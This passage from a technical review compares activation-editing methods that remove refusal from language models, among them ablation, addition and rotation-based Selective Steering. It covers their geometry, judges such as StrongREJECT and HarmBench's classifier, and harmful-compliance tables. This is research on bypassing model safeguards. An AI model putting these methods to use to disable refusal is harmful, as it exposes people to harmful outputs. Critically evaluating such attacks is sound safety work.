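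The same is true of every activation and every angle. The edit doesn't change h − p, the part of the activation perpendicular to the plane. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length after the turn is |h − p|² + |p|², the same as before. Proposition 1 is therefore false for the formula as printed. The error seems to come from confusing a turn to angle 0 with a turn by angle 0, since only a turn by 0 degrees should leave every activation unchanged. Dang and Ngo's own method, which turns activations by a fixed angle, also preserves length, as they correctly prove in Proposition 2.

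A faulty proof doesn't make the experiments wrong, so something else must explain why the methods performed differently. Dang and Ngo tried to isolate the effect of length by applying both formulas at the same depths in three models. The turn by a fixed angle eliminated stock refusal phrases, while the target-angle formula left them in 97% to 98% of answers. But they used the same angle in both formulas, and had chosen it because it worked best for the fixed turn. The same angle gives different results in the two formulas, since a turn by 90 degrees takes h to (−4, 3, 12) and a turn to 90 degrees takes it to (0, 5, 12). Both formulas preserve length, so the test compares a tuned edit with an untuned one that gives the activation a different direction.

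The results also look more like the effect of poorly aimed turns than of damaged activations. If a change in length had damaged the models, their text should have become garbled, but they mostly kept refusing in the usual phrases. Dang and Ngo found that PolyGuard, a safety classifier used as one of the judges, tends to flag garbled text as unsafe, yet in this test it flagged at most 8% of the answers produced with the target-angle formula. The adaptive version uses the same formula and so should have the same flaw, but in Dang and Ngo's main comparison it kept Gemma 2 9B within two percentage points of the unmodified model on each of five benchmarks.

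That main comparison changes both the formula and the depth of the edits, since the older method turns activations throughout the model and the newer one turns them only at selected depths. The two formulas also behave differently when repeated. Turning (5, 0, 12) to angle 0 a second time changes nothing, while turning (−4, 3, 12) by another 90 degrees gives (−3, −4, 12). If a layer passes on a turned activation, turns by a fixed angle can therefore add up, and their total effect depends on how many layers apply them.

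A software bug is another possibility. For instance, if b₁ and b₂ weren't exactly perpendicular, the edit would change the activations' lengths. Measuring lengths before and after the turn would reveal this flaw in a particular implementation.

Both formulas share a subtler problem. Vu and Nguyen turn activations after normalisation, when they lie on an ellipsoid rather than a sphere. A turn moves an activation along a sphere, so it usually takes it off the ellipsoid. Suppose that normalisation has doubled the first coordinate and left the others unchanged. Halving the first coordinate of any normalised activation should then give the same length. For (0, 4, 12) that length is 12.65. If the activation is turned to (4, 0, 12), halving the first coordinate gives (2, 0, 12), with length 12.17. The turn is exact and keeps the activation's length, but it produces an activation that normalisation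 could never have produced. It is unclear whether this matters in practice.

### Too much length, or too little

An edit that makes activations much longer can do harm. Subtracting 6 from the first coordinate takes h to k, which is the ideal result, but it takes k to (−9, 4, 12), with length 15.5. If such additions build up over many layers, each later update turns the activation less, which makes it harder for the model to adjust its behavior as it reads and writes. Ablation largely avoids this problem because it can only shorten an activation, and usually not by much.

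To test whether restoring the length helps, Aparin and Gaintseva added a concept's direction to activations with and without scaling the result back to the original length. The two versions performed very similarly at all strengths, so rescaling did not reliably improve stability. This would be expected if the next block responds mostly to direction, since scaling a vector doesn't change its direction.

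They then compared two ways of bringing every activation to the same angle with the concept's direction. One turned the activation while keeping its length constant, and the other added as much of the direction as needed and let the length grow. The choice made little difference for weak edits, but for strong ones, keeping the length constant often raised perplexity much more and lost more accuracy on MMLU. At the strongest setting, a modest increase in length reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the intended task changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

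The toy example suggests why. Suppose the edit must bring h to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first axis. If the length has to stay at 13, the result is (10.4, 2.5, 7.4), and every other coordinate has shrunk by nearly 40%. Adding to the first coordinate instead gives (16.9, 4, 12), with length 21.1. Both vectors point the same way, so the next block computes the same thing from either. But later layers add their updates to the vector itself, and updates of normal size will outweigh the other features more easily once those features have shrunk. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly hypothesize that a fixed length leaves less capacity for other information when the concept takes up much of it.

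These experiments edited a single layer and didn't test refusal, so they provide little evidence about how refusal responds. Removing a component also differs from adding a large one. Stretching the ablated vector back to length 13 changes its other coordinates by less than 3%, which is unlikely to help or harm much. The experiments do, however, undermine the idea that keeping the length is always safer.

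Of the two length-preserving methods that used a fixed strength, turning every activation by the same angle towards the concept raised perplexity much more at high strength than adding a fixed vector and rescaling did. The average alignment with the concept was the same, but the methods turned individual tokens by different amounts. Activation lengths vary far more in Gemma 2 than in most Llama and Qwen models, so in Gemma a fixed addition will turn some tokens much more than others. An edit can be far too strong for part of the text even when its average strength is reasonable.

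### The wrong neutral point

Marshall and colleagues pointed out that zero is not necessarily the neutral value of the refusal coordinate. This is a problem for ablation, which sets that coordinate to zero, and also for turning, which rotates the activation around the point where both coordinates in the plane of rotation are zero.

Their affine correction, or centred ablation, moves the coordinate to its usual harmless value instead. If the average harmless activation is (5, 4, 12), centring takes h there. This increases the length of h from 13 to 13.6, but it is a better edit than ablation. No turn in the steering plane could do this, because turning keeps the arrow at length 5 and the arrow (5, 4) has length 6.4. If the harmless average were k instead, centred ablation would take h to (−3, 4, 12), which has length 13, and a turn could reach the same point. Whether the best edit preserves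 length therefore depends on where the harmless average is.

Centring repaired the RWKV model by restoring the refusal component to its usual value. Restoring only the activation's length would have left that component at zero.

### Interference with other features

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to measure how much an edit disturbs everything it wasn't meant to change. If the edit takes h to x, then the unintended change along some other feature's direction f is f·(x − h). They square this change and average it over features, which gives

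damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ weights each direction by how harmful it is to disturb. Since nobody can list all of a model's features, Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from activations on ordinary text, so directions in which activations are typically large get a high weight.

Ablation changes h by (−3, 0, 0), while turning h to 90 degrees in the fixed plane changes it by (−3, 1, 0). If the first axis has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 4, the damage is 9 for ablation and 9 + 4 = 13 for the turn. Both edits remove the refusal component completely, but the turn does more damage because it also increases the second coordinate to keep the length of h unchanged.

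Nguyen and colleagues look for the edited activation that does the least damage while keeping its original length and having a chosen alignment with the target direction. They prove that a plain turn in the plane containing h and r is best if an edit of a given size does the same damage in every direction, and also in two related cases where the other features are perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to r. In other cases, a different edit can be better. For example, if changing the second axis does a lot of damage, (0, 4, 12.37) is better than the plainly turned (0, 4.11, 12.33) because it makes up all of the missing length on the third axis.

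In Qwen 2.5 14B, the damage measure's correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker support than it looks, because the points came from two steering methods applied at various strengths, and stronger steering both raises the damage measure and lowers accuracy. Any measure that grows with strength, including the plain distance between h and x, would probably correlate with accuracy too. A better test of the weights would compare edits of equal size that point in different directions.

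The comparison with plain turning comes closer to such a test, and the weights made little difference there. Averaged over a range of strengths, the accuracies of the two methods differed by at most about 0.3 percentage points in all four models, and plain turning was slightly ahead in two. Nguyen and colleagues attribute its small leads to imperfect optimisation, but typical size may also be a poor guide to how much harm an edit does. A change of a given size is relatively ordinary in a direction where activations are often large. If edits do harm by pushing activations to values they rarely take, they should do the most harm in directions where activations hardly vary.

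Their method achieved up to 20% higher accuracy than plain addition at the same rate of harmful answers. It keeps each activation's length and also controls its final angle, while plain addition does neither, so either difference could explain the gain. Aparin and Gaintseva separated these two factors and found that restoring the length alone did little. They edited only one layer, so length may matter more when additions build up over many layers.

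Interference could also plausibly explain why small models break more easily. When Vu and Nguyen turned all activations in the fixed plane without the adaptive condition, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle. The two models with 3 billion parameters often became incoherent, and sometimes answered English requests with refusals in other languages. Vu and Nguyen suggest that a small model has to pack its features more tightly, so several of them share the steering plane. The formula preserves the activations' length in both large and small models, so a change in length can't explain the difference. However, their evidence is indirect, because they didn't identify the competing features.

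### Sensitive directions

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) add a steering vector to a model's activations and measure how the probability of the intended first word responds to small changes in that vector. They call the matrix of second derivatives of this response the steering Hessian. It distinguishes sharp directions, along which the response curves steeply, from flat ones, along which it barely curves.

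Suppose, for example, that the response to a change (a, b) in the steering vector is 50a² + 0.5b². A change of length 1 then has an effect of 50 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times as great in the sharpest direction as in the flattest. Azizi and colleagues attribute most of it to how strongly later layers amplify a small change, which varies from one input to the next.

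The researchers tested 36 combinations of model, layer and task, including one task that aimed to strengthen refusal. The sharp directions made up only 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length. Steering with this sharp part alone moved the first word's probabilities the wrong way for 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the combination. The low end is hardly worse than chance, so "reversal" is a strong word for some of these cases.

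Removing the sharp part from the full vector is a better test of whether length matters. If that part makes up 5% of the squared length, removing it shortens the vector by about 2.5% and turns it by about 13 degrees. Yet Azizi and colleagues report that the cleaned vector beat the original in open-ended writing in all 25 combinations they tested. Such a small change in length is unlikely to explain the improvement. The original vector's direction probably caused the harm, which would mean that a small component can have a disproportionate effect even in a vector of ordinary length.

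The same thing could happen with a rotation. If the steering plane includes a sharp direction, a rotation can move an activation far along it without changing the activation's length. Azizi and colleagues studied added vectors, not rotations, so this is an inference from their results, but the geometry of rotation doesn't rule it out.

### Edits at unsuitable depths

A direction is useful only at depths where the model represents the feature. Dang and Ngo found that in the early layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. The two groups separate in the middle layers and come somewhat closer again towards the end. Editing the early layers therefore removes no clear refusal signal, but still changes whatever else uses those coordinates.

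Dang and Ngo tested this in the same three models by applying one fixed turn to activations in different sets of layers. Turning them in only the first half of the layers, or in a random half, barely changed refusal. Turning them in every layer suppressed refusal phrases but appears to have damaged the text. In the smallest model, PolyGuard flagged 98% of the answers as unsafe, while HarmBench's classifier rated only 31% as harmful. They attribute this gap to incoherent or repetitive output. Turning activations only in layers where the two groups were well separated produced much higher rates of harmful answers and narrowed the gap. In the smallest model, PolyGuard then flagged 94% of the answers and HarmBench's classifier 74%.

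The comparison favours the selected depths somewhat, because Dang and Ngo chose the angle that worked best for those depths. Even so, it casts doubt on their claim about length. Every version in this test turned activations by a fixed angle, which preserves length, as their Proposition 2 correctly states, yet one version still seems to have broken the model. To show that length matters for removing refusal, an experiment would have to change only the length and keep the direction, plane and depths constant. Aparin and Gaintseva did this for other concepts, and the activations that kept their length exactly did not hold up best.

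## How can a clean removal of refusal be told from a broken model?

An edited model's refusal rate can fall to zero because the model now answers harmful requests or because it can no longer write a sensible sentence. Dang and Ngo report an example of the difference in *Selective Steering*. They edited Gemma 2 9B in several ways and tested it on 104 harmful requests and five ordinary benchmarks. All figures below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

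| Measure | After ablation | After activation addition |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a stock refusal phrase | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Answers PolyGuard rates unsafe | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Answers HarmBench's classifier rates harmful | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Answers a general-purpose language model rates harmful | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Repetition | 0.002 | 0.97 |
| Language consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression ratio | 0.53 | 0.075 |
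| Average accuracy on five benchmarks | 0.77 | 0.00 |

Activation addition broke Gemma rather than making it compliant. Nearly all the text it produced was repetition, and it got every question wrong on every benchmark. Guessing would get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the model wasn't producing readable answers at all. Gemma never used a refusal phrase and PolyGuard rated every answer unsafe, so on those two measures alone the edit would seem to have removed refusal completely. The other two judges rated none of the answers harmful.

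Ablation, by contrast, left Gemma's average accuracy unchanged at 0.77, but the model mostly didn't comply. Only 8 of its 104 answers contained a refusal phrase, and HarmBench's classifier rated only 12 as harmful, so most of the others probably avoided the request without using one.

In all eight models that Dang and Ngo tested, activation addition and the non-adaptive turn to a target angle have identical scores for refusal phrases and from all three judges, to the last printed digit. Two different edits are unlikely to agree on 32 numbers, so one set of scores may be a copy of the other. The diagnosis for Gemma holds either way, because both edits left it with repetition near 1 and almost no correct benchmark answers.

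### Judging the answers to harmful requests

Phrase matching searches answers for stock refusal phrases. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but Vu and Nguyen point out that it only detects memorised phrases and doesn't assess coherence or harm. They also had a language model sort answers into four groups, two of which phrase matching can misclassify. "Indirect" answers start reluctantly and then comply, so an opening apology can get them counted as refusals. Phrase matching can also count "redirect" answers as compliance, because they steer away from the request without openly refusing. An English phrase list also misses refusals in other languages.

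*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automated judges with five people who rated 1,361 answers to harmful requests, most of them disguised with jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while HarmBench's classifier overrated them by only 0.013. Phrase matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from the human raters, with a rank correlation of −0.39.

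Safety classifiers can behave unpredictably on text that isn't really an answer. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) divided 240 answers from an edited Gemma 2 9B into 120 fluent ones and 120 that had collapsed into repetition. Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier agreed on the fluent answers, but Llama Guard 3 rated 98.3% of the collapsed ones harmful, compared with 1.7% for HarmBench's classifier.

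This disagreement can change the result of a comparison. Llama Guard classified 64.8% of answers as harmful after the edit that often made the model collapse, against 18.4% after another edit. When Dang and Ngo counted collapsed answers as failures, the rates became 15.8% and 17.3%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. HarmBench's classifier gives collapsed text a low score, which is better for measuring whether an attacker got help but could also make a broken model look safe.

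StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues developed, also requires an answer to be useful. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5 and is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Gibberish should get the lowest rating on both and so score 0, the same as a refusal. An answer can still be specific, convincing and wrong, which this formula doesn't penalise.

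Far fewer attacks may count as successes when the answers must be useful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a family of translation-based attacks on 50 requests in each of three models. Phrase matching counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes, but a judge following StrongREJECT's instructions counted only 4. For one model, they inspected the 50 selected answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Their judge was a different language model from the one Souly and colleagues had validated, so the figure of 4 is also uncertain.

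A model can get a low StrongREJECT score because it refuses to help or because it is unable to. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues tried jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model already trained to answer harmful requests. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The equivalent check for an edited model is to test how well it handles ordinary requests.

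### Measuring the text itself

Perplexity, the measure of how hard a text is to predict, comes from the probabilities p₁ to p_T that a model gives to the text's T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

A broken model stuck in a loop can have a lower perplexity than one writing good prose, because once a text has repeated the same three words several times, the next word is almost certain. Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and about 1.01 if every token has a probability of 0.99. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo treat perplexity above 2 as a sign of instability, which can catch garbled text but not loops.

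Perplexity should also be calculated with the unmodified model, as Vu and Nguyen did, because an edited model might assign high probability to its own garbled text. They found that perplexity fell below its normal level at the angles where models complied most, and conclude that harmful answers were more probable than refusals all along. That may be right, but slight repetition would also lower perplexity, so a measure of repetition is needed as well.

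Dang and Ngo measure repetition by counting 4-grams, which are runs of four consecutive tokens or words. The score is the share of 4-grams that repeat an earlier one in the same text. A single word repeated 100 times contains 97 identical 4-grams, so it scores 96/97, or about 0.99. Random words score 0 if no 4-gram repeats, even though they are also nonsense.

The compression ratio is a text's compressed size divided by its original size. Repetitive text has a low ratio, even if the repeated pattern is too long or irregular to show up in 4-gram counts. Random characters and very short answers compress poorly, so they get good scores, and a one-line refusal can look better than a long, fluent reply. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo count an answer as collapsed only if it is at least 200 bytes long and compresses to less than a fifth of its size.

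Language consistency is the share of characters that are Latin letters or common symbols such as digits and punctuation. It detects language switches such as one from English into Chinese. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.31 after activation addition. But a model that repeats itself in English gets a perfect score, as Gemma did, and so would one that wrongly switched into French.

*Selective Steering* compares the rotation methods' harmful-compliance rates at each method's best angle, but reports their repetition, language consistency and compression as averages over the whole circle of angles. These averages include angles at which the model still refuses in fluent English, so they don't show how well the model writes at the angle chosen for compliance.

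### What benchmark accuracy misses

A large drop on an ordinary benchmark is strong evidence of damage, but a stable score is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. In *Centered Ablation*, edits that changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by at most 0.7 percentage points altered up to 88% of the model's written answers to harmless requests. Dang and Ngo counted an answer as altered if its text was less than 50% similar to the original. A multiple-choice question only tests which of four letters the model picks, and that choice can stay the same even if the model's prose changes a lot. An altered answer isn't necessarily worse, so Dang and Ngo also had another model compare the two versions.

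Benchmarks can also make damage look worse than it is. Vu and Nguyen found that an edited 3-billion-parameter Qwen model often solved school mathematics problems correctly but didn't write the answer in the expected format. A strict scoring program marked these answers wrong, while a more flexible one took the last number in the text as the answer. Failing to follow the format is still damage, but it is different from losing the ability to do arithmetic.

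### How much of a difference is chance?

If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of n test requests, the standard error of that share is approximately

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 0.78 on 104 requests, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 104), or about 0.04. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 0.70 to 0.86. The standard error is also 0.04 for an accuracy of 0.80 on a 100-question benchmark, the size that both rotation papers used. On such a benchmark, a rise from 0.93 to 0.94 is one more correct answer. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 at a rate of 0.78 would take about 1,700 requests.

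When two methods are tested on the same requests, only the requests where their results differ help compare them. In Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench's classifier labeled 81 answers harmful with adaptive turning and 77 with activation addition. These totals would be the strongest evidence for turning if the methods differed on just four requests and turning succeeded on all four. Even then, two equally good methods would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight (2 × ½⁴).

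The standard error accounts only for variation from the choice of test requests. The results also depend on the prompts used to calculate the refusal direction, so in *Centered Ablation* Dang and Ngo repeated each experiment with six samples of those prompts.

### The best of 36 settings

Rotation can use any angle, and both rotation papers tested it every 10 degrees, which gives 36 settings. The comparison in *Selective Steering* favours rotation because it uses each rotation method at the angle with its highest harmful-compliance rate, but gives ablation and activation addition only one setting each.

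The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. If five angles each have a true rate of 0.70 and are measured on 104 requests with independent errors, the highest measured rate will average about 0.75. With 36 such angles, it would average almost 0.80. The real bias is probably nearer 0.05, or smaller, because many angles are clearly worse and neighbouring angles tend to produce similar answers.

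Tuning also gives a method an advantage. Activation addition has an adjustable strength, and the broken Gemma might have worked at a lower one. The result therefore shows only that one particular addition broke the model, not that addition generally does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which attack works better rest on rates that are not comparable. One method's best result over 36 settings measures something different from another method's result at a single setting.

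The bias is worse if researchers choose the setting on the same requests they use for the final score. Dang and Ngo calculated their directions from 416 instructions in AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and tested the edits on the other 104. They don't describe a separate set of requests for choosing the angle, so they appear to have used the test requests. Vu and Nguyen used a split of the same size but plotted the results for every angle, which avoids the problem unless a reader looks only at the best one. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo compare all the edits at one fixed strength and test them on a different dataset from the one they used to calculate the directions.

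The largest gaps in *Selective Steering* are too big to be due to chance alone, such as the rate of 0.74 with the paper's own method against 0.25 with ablation in the smallest Qwen model, but a gap of five percentage points could easily be.

### A fair comparison

To test whether turning is cleaner than ablation, researchers should use the same refusal direction and the same layers for both. Otherwise, any improvement could come from a better direction or a better choice of layers. It is also reasonable to compare complete methods, each with its own directions and layers, if every method gets the same opportunity for tuning.

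Researchers should compare the damage from different edits at the same level of effect. If one edit produces useful harmful answers to 80% of requests and another to 30%, the second may do less damage only because it changes less. Ordinary ablation has no adjustable strength, so it is simplest to weaken the other edit until its effect matches. The number of attempts per request must also match, because repeated attempts can get answers even from an unmodified model. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues asked an unmodified Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase. The StrongREJECT-style judge counted at least one success for half of the requests.

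The requests used to calculate the direction, choose the settings and measure the final result should not overlap. Many requests in AdvBench are near-duplicates. Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions, so a random split will usually put similar requests on both sides. Testing on another dataset, after removing duplicates, would be better.

Answers need to be long enough for problems to appear. The published example of one jailbreak was a cut-off GPT-4 answer that seemed to begin harmful instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the jailbreak, the complete answers they obtained were mostly empty or incoherent. Refusal can also return late in an answer. Dang and Ngo saw Gemma answers that began normally and then avoided the request.

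Several judges should then rate the same saved answers, with collapsed text counted as a failure. People who don't know which edit produced each answer should check a sample, including answers on which the judges disagree. This need not be expensive, as Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 for their human ratings. A random edit is also a useful control. Vu and Nguyen turned activations in a random plane and found little or no effect on refusal in five of six models, which suggests that their results depended on the plane they chose and weren't just a general effect of disturbing the model.

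## Do rotations remove refusal with less damage?

Published comparisons show that rotation produces harmful answers more often than ablation. The evidence that rotation does less damage is much weaker, because ablation did little damage in the same tests.

Most of the evidence comes from two papers. Vu and Nguyen introduced Angular Steering, which rotates activations to a target angle. In January 2026, Dang and Ngo introduced Selective Steering, which rotates activations by a fixed angle only at layers where harmful and harmless requests fall on opposite sides of the refusal direction. Both papers tested their edits on 104 AdvBench requests. The table gives harmful-compliance rates from 0 to 1, according to HarmBench's classifier. The 2025 columns come from Vu and Nguyen, and the 2026 columns from Dang and Ngo. No unmodified model scored above 0.07.

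| Model | Ablation, 2025 | Addition, 2025 | Adaptive rotation, 2025 | Ablation, 2026 | Addition, 2026 | Adaptive rotation, 2026 | Selective Steering, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.72 | – | – | – | – |
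| Llama 3.2 1B | – | – | – | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Every rotation in the table beat ablation in every model. The smallest gap between Selective Steering and ablation, in Llama 3.2 1B, was 0.25, too large to be sampling error. Rotation had no such lead over addition. The two tied in all six of Vu and Nguyen's models and were within 0.05 of each other in Dang and Ngo's larger Llama and Qwen models.

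In their abstract, Dang and Ngo report that Selective Steering produces harmful answers at 5.5 times the rate of earlier methods. That figure compares it with the weakest of those methods on the smallest Qwen model, where the rates were 0.74 and 0.13. On the same model, Selective Steering's rate was about 3 times that of ablation and 1.9 times that of adaptive rotation. In five of the eight models, the rates for Selective Steering and adaptive rotation were within 0.03 of each other.

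### What the extra compliance costs

Dang and Ngo also tested each edited model on 100-question benchmarks. The next table shows the total number of correct answers out of 400 on four of them, which cover science, school mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. It leaves out TruthfulQA, whose questions overlap with topics that models refuse.

| Model | Unmodified | Ablation | Addition | Adaptive rotation | Selective Steering |
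|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 247 | 233 | 24 | 237 | 240 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 282 | 274 | 1 | 265 | 281 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 303 | 303 | 277 | 295 | 305 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 167 | 154 | 38 | 158 | 165 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 248 | 237 | 178 | 252 | 248 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 283 | 282 | 211 | 279 | 285 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 233 | 237 | 0 | 86 | 234 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 313 | 313 | 0 | 312 | 313 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, Selective Steering raised the harmful-compliance rate from 0.06 to 0.78, while ablation raised it to 0.33. Both left the benchmark scores within two answers of the original. Across the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ablation lost one correct answer in 1,200, so no other method could have done noticeably less damage on these tests. The advantage of Selective Steering in these models is more compliance at the same level of ability.

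Ablation leaves more room for improvement on the four smaller Llama and Qwen models, where it lowered the number of correct answers by 46 out of 1,600, or 2.9 percentage points. Selective Steering lowered it by 10, or 0.6 points. Selective Steering also produced more harmful answers, so its smaller loss isn't the result of a weaker edit. This is the best evidence in either paper that a rotation can remove refusal with less damage than ablation. But the difference is small, and it doesn't appear in Gemma 2 2B, which answered four more questions correctly after ablation.

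The stability of Selective Steering's scores is also a little surprising. The method has no adaptive condition, so it rotates activations for harmless questions as well as harmful ones. Yet six of the eight models got exactly the same score on WinoGrande, the common-sense test, as before the edit. Only one model's score was unchanged after ablation, which should usually move activations less. The rotation may not affect whatever the models use to answer these questions, but someone should confirm that the edit was active while the benchmarks ran, preferably on longer tests.

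Ablation left the average TruthfulQA score across the eight models unchanged. Adaptive rotation lowered the score by 16 points in Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 41 in Gemma 2 2B.

The measures of text quality don't favour Selective Steering over ablation either. Ablation gave less repetitive text in five of the eight models. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation's repetition score was 0.002, while Selective Steering's averaged 0.15 and varied widely between settings. Selective Steering had the better compression ratio in seven models, but its figures are averages over all angles, so that comparison is unreliable.

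### Where unselective rotation fails

Selective Steering has a much clearer advantage over addition and the earlier rotations. Standard rotation, which lacks the adaptive condition, left Qwen 2.5 3B with one correct answer out of 400 and both Gemma models with none. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 167 correct answers to 38. HarmBench's classifier still rated 70% of the Llama model's answers to harmful requests as harmful, and 51% of Qwen 2.5 3B's. A model can therefore lose most of its ability on ordinary tasks and still produce text that a fairly careful classifier counts as harmful.

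The adaptive condition fixed most of this, but not in Gemma 2 2B, which answered 86 questions correctly, against 233 before the edit. With Selective Steering, the same model answered 234 correctly. Dang and Ngo's experiments with different sets of layers suggest that most of the improvement probably comes from not editing unsuitable layers. Ablation could also skip those layers, but Dang and Ngo didn't test this.

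The two papers contradict each other on Gemma 2 9B. Vu and Nguyen report that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including this one, stayed coherent at every angle under standard rotation. In Dang and Ngo's tests, the same method gave Gemma an average repetition score of 0.99, with almost no variation between angles. Even adaptive rotation averaged 0.51. Vu and Nguyen measured perplexities between 2.1 and 2.3 for this model with the fixed plane, close to the unmodified model's 2.2. Constant repetition would have pushed perplexity towards 1. The two groups probably implemented the rotation differently, so the collapse of Gemma 2 9B is not good evidence of a problem with rotation itself.

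Vu and Nguyen compared coherence between two planes of rotation, not between rotation and ablation. In all six models, peak perplexity was lower in their fixed plane than in the changing plane implicit in older methods. The peaks ranged from 2.3 to 17.2 in the fixed plane and from 13.0 to 62.2 in the changing one. Perplexity also varied less between neighbouring angles in the fixed plane. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average change was 0.8, compared with 12.3 in the changing plane.

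This steadiness is useful for adjusting refusal gradually, since a small error in the angle does little harm. It matters less for removing refusal, which needs only one setting that works. Ablation corresponds to one point on the older plane's circle, where benchmark accuracy was close to normal. The compliance rates in Vu and Nguyen's comparison with ablation and addition all come from the older plane, so they don't test the fixed plane that Vu and Nguyen recommend.

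### An ablation that changed nothing

Vu and Nguyen's ablation had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B by any of three measures. The model used a stock refusal phrase in 96 of its 104 answers both before and after ablation. Both times, HarmBench's classifier classified 6 answers as harmful and Llama Guard 3 classified 4 as harmful.

This conflicts with earlier results. Arditi and colleagues reduced the share of answers containing refusal phrases from 95% to 1% in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Wang and colleagues later stopped most refusals in Llama 3.1 8B itself by deleting a small subspace. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* also tested removal in this model, to check that its refusal direction behaved as expected. Results for Gemma 2 9B conflict in a similar way. After Vu and Nguyen's ablation, the model still used refusal phrases in all 104 answers, but in *There Is More to Refusal in Large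 Language Models*, it refused at most 11% of requests about hate speech or crime after the removal of one safety-derived direction.

The way Vu and Nguyen chose the refusal direction may explain part of the failure. They took candidates from different depths and kept the one most similar to the others on average, while Arditi and colleagues kept the one whose removal worked best. Vu and Nguyen call the 2024 method manual selection, but it also uses a rule, and that rule tests the effect that matters. High similarity shows that many layers represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests in a similar way, but not that the model relies on that difference when it refuses. Vu and Nguyen accept that another choice might have given better results, and say they wanted to study control rather than maximise performance.

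Other work suggests that the choice of direction matters a lot. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) tested the difference-in-means direction from every layer and kept the best performer. *Centered Ablation*, a study of ablation at the last layer, reports that ablating the direction that best separated the two kinds of request was the least effective.

A poor direction could still work well for addition and rotation, which used the same direction as ablation and reached a rate of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the study of 11 refusal categories, adding almost any category's direction caused refusal, while removing a single category's direction usually had little effect. Removal seems to need a better direction than addition does. If so, giving every method the same mediocre direction puts ablation at a disadvantage.

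However, direction selection probably isn't the whole explanation. Dang and Ngo used the same rule to choose the direction for Selective Steering, and presumably for their ablation baseline too. In the same Llama model, their ablation had some effect, though a weak one: it reduced refusal phrases to 53% of answers and produced a harmful-compliance rate of 0.33. Three scores that exactly match those of the unmodified model could also mean that the software never applied the edit or that someone copied a row of results. Comparing the saved answers would help settle this, because without the edit, a model that generates answers without randomness would give exactly the same answers as the unmodified model.

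The ablation results also vary between the two papers in the other models they share. In all five, Dang and Ngo's ablation produced more harmful answers than Vu and Nguyen's, by 0.12 to 0.43. The adaptive-rotation results differ by at most 0.13, even though the two papers rotated activations in different planes. In Llama 3.2 3B, the two ablation baselines differ by 0.43, which is more than Selective Steering's lead over ablation (0.32). A large part of that lead could therefore depend on how well the researchers implemented ablation.

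### Addition as a baseline

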